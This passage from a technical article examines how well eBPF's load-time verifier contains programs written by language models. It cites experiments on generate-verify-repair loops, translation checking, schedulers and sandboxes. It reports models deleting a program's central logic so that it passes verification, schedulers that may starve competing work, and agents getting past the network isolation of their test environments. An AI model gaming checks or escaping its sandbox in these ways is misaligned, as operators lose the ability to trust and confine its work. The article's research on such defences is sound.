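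It also caught published exploits for three verifier errors, because it calculates memory accesses independently. That makes it a useful second check on untrusted users' programs, but it adds code that must be trusted. The researchers wrote models of the helpers by hand, and these may need changes for each kernel version. Its memory rules cover maps and the program's input, so they suit packet processing much better than tracing, where programs read memory throughout the kernel. The administrator also has to write a correct policy for each program and deny loading rights to any process that could otherwise bypass the service.

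## Can load-time checks contain programs written by language models?

Signatures and KrakenGuard's policies both depend on someone knowing what a program is for, but a person who loads a program written by a language model may never have read its code. The verifier still checks every program the same way, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### Generate, verify, repair

Most systems that write eBPF programs with a language model use the same loop. The model writes a program from a request in English, and a compiler and the verifier check it. If either reports an error, the system adds the error message to its next request to the model. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a program or the system runs out of attempts. The kernel never runs a rejected program, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money.

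Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Kgent*, added another check to this loop. They used the September 2023 version of GPT-4 to write programs in bpftrace, a compact tracing language that compiles to eBPF. The model then added assertions about what the program should compute, and a symbolic execution tool tested whether they held for every input. The kernel's verifier came last. These are the results for 40 requests, which the researchers judged by reading the programs:

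| System | Correct | Accepted but wrong | No accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 30% | 2.5% | 67.5% |
| With feedback from errors | 60% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| With assertions and symbolic execution too | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Full system, with more example programs | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

Feedback doubled the share of correct programs but tripled the share that passed and did the wrong thing. The tripling was from one program to three out of 40 requests, so it is only weak evidence that feedback makes such errors more common.

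The paper's worked example shows how a wrong program can also pass the extra check. The user asked for the addresses and ports of all TCP connections, over IPv4 and IPv6, with the ports in host byte order. The kernel stores the source port in host byte order and the destination port in network byte order. The model's first program printed both as stored, so only the destination port was wrong. Its assertions required the program to swap the bytes of both ports, so the check failed. The second program swapped both, which corrected the destination port but made the source port wrong. It also still treated every address as IPv4. Zheng, Yang and colleagues list port byte order and missing IPv6 support among the errors that pass the compiler and the verifier in *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, their slides for a talk on Kgent.

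### Programs that load but do the wrong thing

A user needs a generated program to load, to do what they asked and to do no harm. Loading is by far the easiest of these. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the log-analysis tool bpfix, gave three models 75 faulty programs, each with the verifier's log, and asked for repairs. GLM 5.2 returned 64 programs that loaded, but only 28 of them passed tests of their behaviour. Qwen3.6 27B returned 53 that loaded, of which 22 passed. The much smaller Qwen2.5 3B returned three that loaded, and none passed the tests. When the researchers replaced the log with bpfix's explanation, each of the two larger models produced 38 correct repairs.

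In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on translating eBPF programs from C to Rust, a task with an exact standard of correctness. Their system runs the bytecode of both versions symbolically. A solver then looks for an input that makes the two versions return different values, leave different data in a map or send different events to user space. A separate check rejects Rust code that avoids the safe interfaces of Aya, the Rust library for eBPF.

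The researchers first let four coding agents work on 51 programs without Heimdall, then gave the same agents its checks:

| Model | Loads | Obeys the safety rules | Matches the original | Passes all three | Passes all three with Heimdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 40 |

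The low totals without Heimdall probably exaggerate how bad the translations were. Across all the study's runs, with and without Heimdall, 73% of the translations that failed on safety had declared a fixed setting in a way that let user space change it, which is poor practice but often harmless. A translation could also fail to match the original because it kept data in a map instead of a global variable. Even so, 49 of Opus's programs loaded, but the solver could show only 11 to be equivalent.

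The last column shows that the models could do the task once they had the right feedback. When two versions differ, Heimdall supplies an input that exposes the difference. The verifier can't do this because it has no record of what the program should compute. On a larger set of 115 programs, Opus with Heimdall produced 109 that the solver proved equivalent, at an average of $3.04 each. The proofs assume that every helper call succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros.

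### Harm that the verifier permits

Heimdall's comparisons also exposed nine bugs in the original programs, which people had written and the verifier had accepted. The tool `filetop`, which records the names of files in use, copied 4,096 bytes from the address of each name. Most names are far shorter, so it also passed neighbouring kernel memory to user space, including addresses that reveal where the kernel is loaded. In BMC, the Memcached cache, some programs returned 2 to let a packet through. That is correct for XDP programs, but these ran at a different network hook, where 2 means "drop the packet".

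Neither program broke the verifier's rules. `filetop` was allowed to read kernel memory and wrote only to its own buffer, and 2 is a valid result at both hooks. Language models can copy such mistakes. When models translated two similar tools, they kept the oversized read and, like the originals, didn't check whether it had succeeded.

### Generated schedulers

Task schedulers are a harder test, because a scheduler consists of several eBPF functions and a user-space program that have to work together. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to write a scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts worked. It took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and about $6, and the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's own on some workloads. Another attempt ended in pseudo-code, and the third produced a tool that only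 observes scheduling.

In *MorphSched* (November 2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues reported schedulers written by GPT-5.5 for 120 combinations of machine, application and competing workload. All the final versions loaded and remained stable during the tests. On average, they improved the application's main performance measure by 26.5% over Linux's default scheduler. These results are only partly due to better models. MorphSched also gives the model a working 670-line framework, in which it fills in four files, and a database of 58 kernel functions it may call.

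In a sample of 69 attempts by this system, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier and 33 ran but missed their performance target, so getting a program accepted was no longer the main difficulty.

A scheduler can speed up one application by starving all the others, and the verifier has no rule against this. The kernel removes an eBPF scheduler that leaves a task waiting too long, but milder unfairness can continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told only to improve one application may do this, so MorphSched also requires the competing work to keep a set share of its speed. In a test with the database Redis, the 99th-percentile response time fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, and the competing program kept 89% of its throughput. SchedCP, a system by Zheng and colleagues, analyses the code for starvation and unfairness, tests it in a small virtual machine, and then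 deploys it gradually, reverting if performance drops.

### How models respond to rejection

Starovoitov observed in 2026 that language models tend to give up when they hit verifier errors. His proposal to accept ordinary Rust and add run-time checks would spare them some of these errors, and the new error reports in Linux 7.3 should make others easier to fix. The published experiments only partly support his observation. Dasu and colleagues noticed that the GPT-5.4 agent tended to stop early, after an average of 8 minutes compared with 23 for Opus. But with Heimdall, all 51 of the GPT-5.4 agent's programs passed the verifier, so the errors it left unfixed came from the other checks.

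Zhang and colleagues also saw models make two kinds of bad changes in simple repair loops. Some models keep adding redundant checks, which slow down code that runs at every task switch. Others delete the program's central logic, because a program that does very little is easy to verify. MorphSched counters both by returning to an earlier version after a series of failures and giving the model a summary of what not to try again. The paper doesn't report how often either kind occurred.

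### Could retries lead to the verifier's own errors?

A program without its central logic is useless but safe. A more serious possibility is that a model keeps changing an unsafe program until it finds a version that the verifier wrongly accepts. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt gives a safe program that the verifier accepts, and *u* the chance that it gives an unsafe one that the verifier accepts. If the attempts are independent and continue until one passes, the chance that the final program is unsafe is

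*u* / (*s* + *u*)

If *u* is 0.01% and *s* is 20%, about one final program in 2,000 is unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 after a single attempt. If *s* is also 0.01%, half of final programs are unsafe. The risk is therefore greatest when the verifier rejects almost every safe version of a program, so false rejections are a security concern as well as a nuisance.

Real attempts are not independent, because the model revises the code in response to each error. This normally makes a safe solution more likely. But the verifier's log also shows the range calculated for each register, which would be useful to someone looking for an error in those calculations.

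There is no direct evidence that a model has reached a verifier error while working on an ordinary task. None of these studies reports a case, but none was designed to measure this, and their tests might miss an invalid memory access. The indirect evidence shows only that this is possible. The fuzzer Buzzer exposed a pruning error with random programs, and Claude found many flaws by reading the verifier's source. Agents have also got around other restrictions. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* cites OpenAI's 2026 disclosure that agents had found ways past the network isolation of their test environments.

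One precaution is to run a second, independent checker, such as PREVAIL, without showing its messages to the language model. The model then cannot adapt its program to that checker's mistakes.

### Agents that write fixes for running kernels

Some developers want agents to write eBPF programs for production machines. Borkmann and Fastabend argue for this in the abstract of a talk on shirudo, submitted to the Linux Plumbers Conference of October 2026. They argue that models such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have made it urgent to deploy security fixes, but large fleets take a long time to patch and reboot. They expect an agent, working closely with the machine's operator, to write eBPF programs that block attacks in the meantime. They deliberately gave shirudo no configuration language of its own because they find that agents work much better with code.

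The abstract gives no success rates. Signatures in shirudo can show that the operator approved an agent's program, and the verifier can keep the program from corrupting the kernel. Neither shows that the program stops the attack or lets legitimate requests through. An operator under pressure to act within hours also has little time to review the code.

The verifier still gives eBPF programs an advantage over kernel modules, whose memory accesses are not checked before they run. Edge reports that Starovoitov argued in 2023 that all kernel modules should be written as eBPF programs for this reason. The argument is stronger if a language model wrote the code and nobody has read it closely.

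### What other machine-written code lacks

Load-time checking works for eBPF because of four conditions, and most other code that models write meets only some of them:

| Condition | eBPF programs | Other machine-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs | The verifier simulates at most a million instructions | Scripts are often short, but they call large libraries |
| A fixed interface | Each program type has a list of permitted functions | Ordinary programs can open files, use the network and start other programs |
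| Known types | BTF describes kernel structures and functions | True of Rust, but Python determines most types at run time |
| A stated safety policy | The same basic rules protect the kernel from every program | What counts as harm depends on the task |

A platform can create the first three conditions by accepting only short plug-ins in a typed language and giving them a few functions to call. Writing the policy is harder. The kernel's developers could write general rules because no eBPF program has a good reason to corrupt kernel memory, but deleting a thousand files may be what a user wants from a clean-up script and a disaster in another program. Certificates don't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to state what the proof should establish.

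Language models do not reliably state what a program's results must satisfy. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, the language of the Veritas specification, which lets programmers include such statements. On one set of programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 9,731 programs, but only 10.87% of them contained one. For the rest, the verifier had no stated requirement to check the results against, so its approval was no evidence that the answers were right.

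### Confining code while it runs

Virtual machines and WebAssembly avoid most of these conditions because they don't need to predict what a program will do. A WebAssembly runtime confines a program to its own memory and lets it call only the functions the host provides. A virtual machine gives the program its own operating system. According to the hosting company Vercel, small virtual machines with a separate kernel for each workload have become the standard way to run agents' code. Either method can run long programs in any language it supports, and the user only has to decide which files, functions and network connections to make available.

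That decision matters as much as the barrier. Vercel points out that an agent's code doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the operator has overlooked one network path. A program can also misuse access it legitimately has, for instance by sending a customer's data to an address the operator allows.

Confinement also has a trusted computing base. For WebAssembly, it includes the compiler, the runtime and every function the host provides, which can contain the same kinds of mistakes as eBPF helpers. For a virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor, the software that emulates hardware devices, and the parts of the host's kernel that handle the machine's traffic. Yibelo reports that after Vercel offered $1 million in August 2026 to anyone who could break its sandbox for agents' code, researchers found a way to escape from a virtual machine into its host through a flaw in Linux's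 networking code.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products on six measures, including how much of the host each exposes to attack, its record of known flaws and how quickly it receives fixes. Architecture differed clearly between virtual machines, containers and kernels that run as ordinary processes, but not between products of the same kind. The paper concludes that no single measure is enough to rank the products.

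Confinement also can't replace the verifier for code that has to act on the host's kernel. A scheduler inside a virtual machine controls only that machine's tasks, and a fix for a kernel flaw has to run in the kernel that has the flaw. A virtual machine is useful for testing such programs, and SchedCP uses one this way, but the host's verifier still has to check them before they run on the host.
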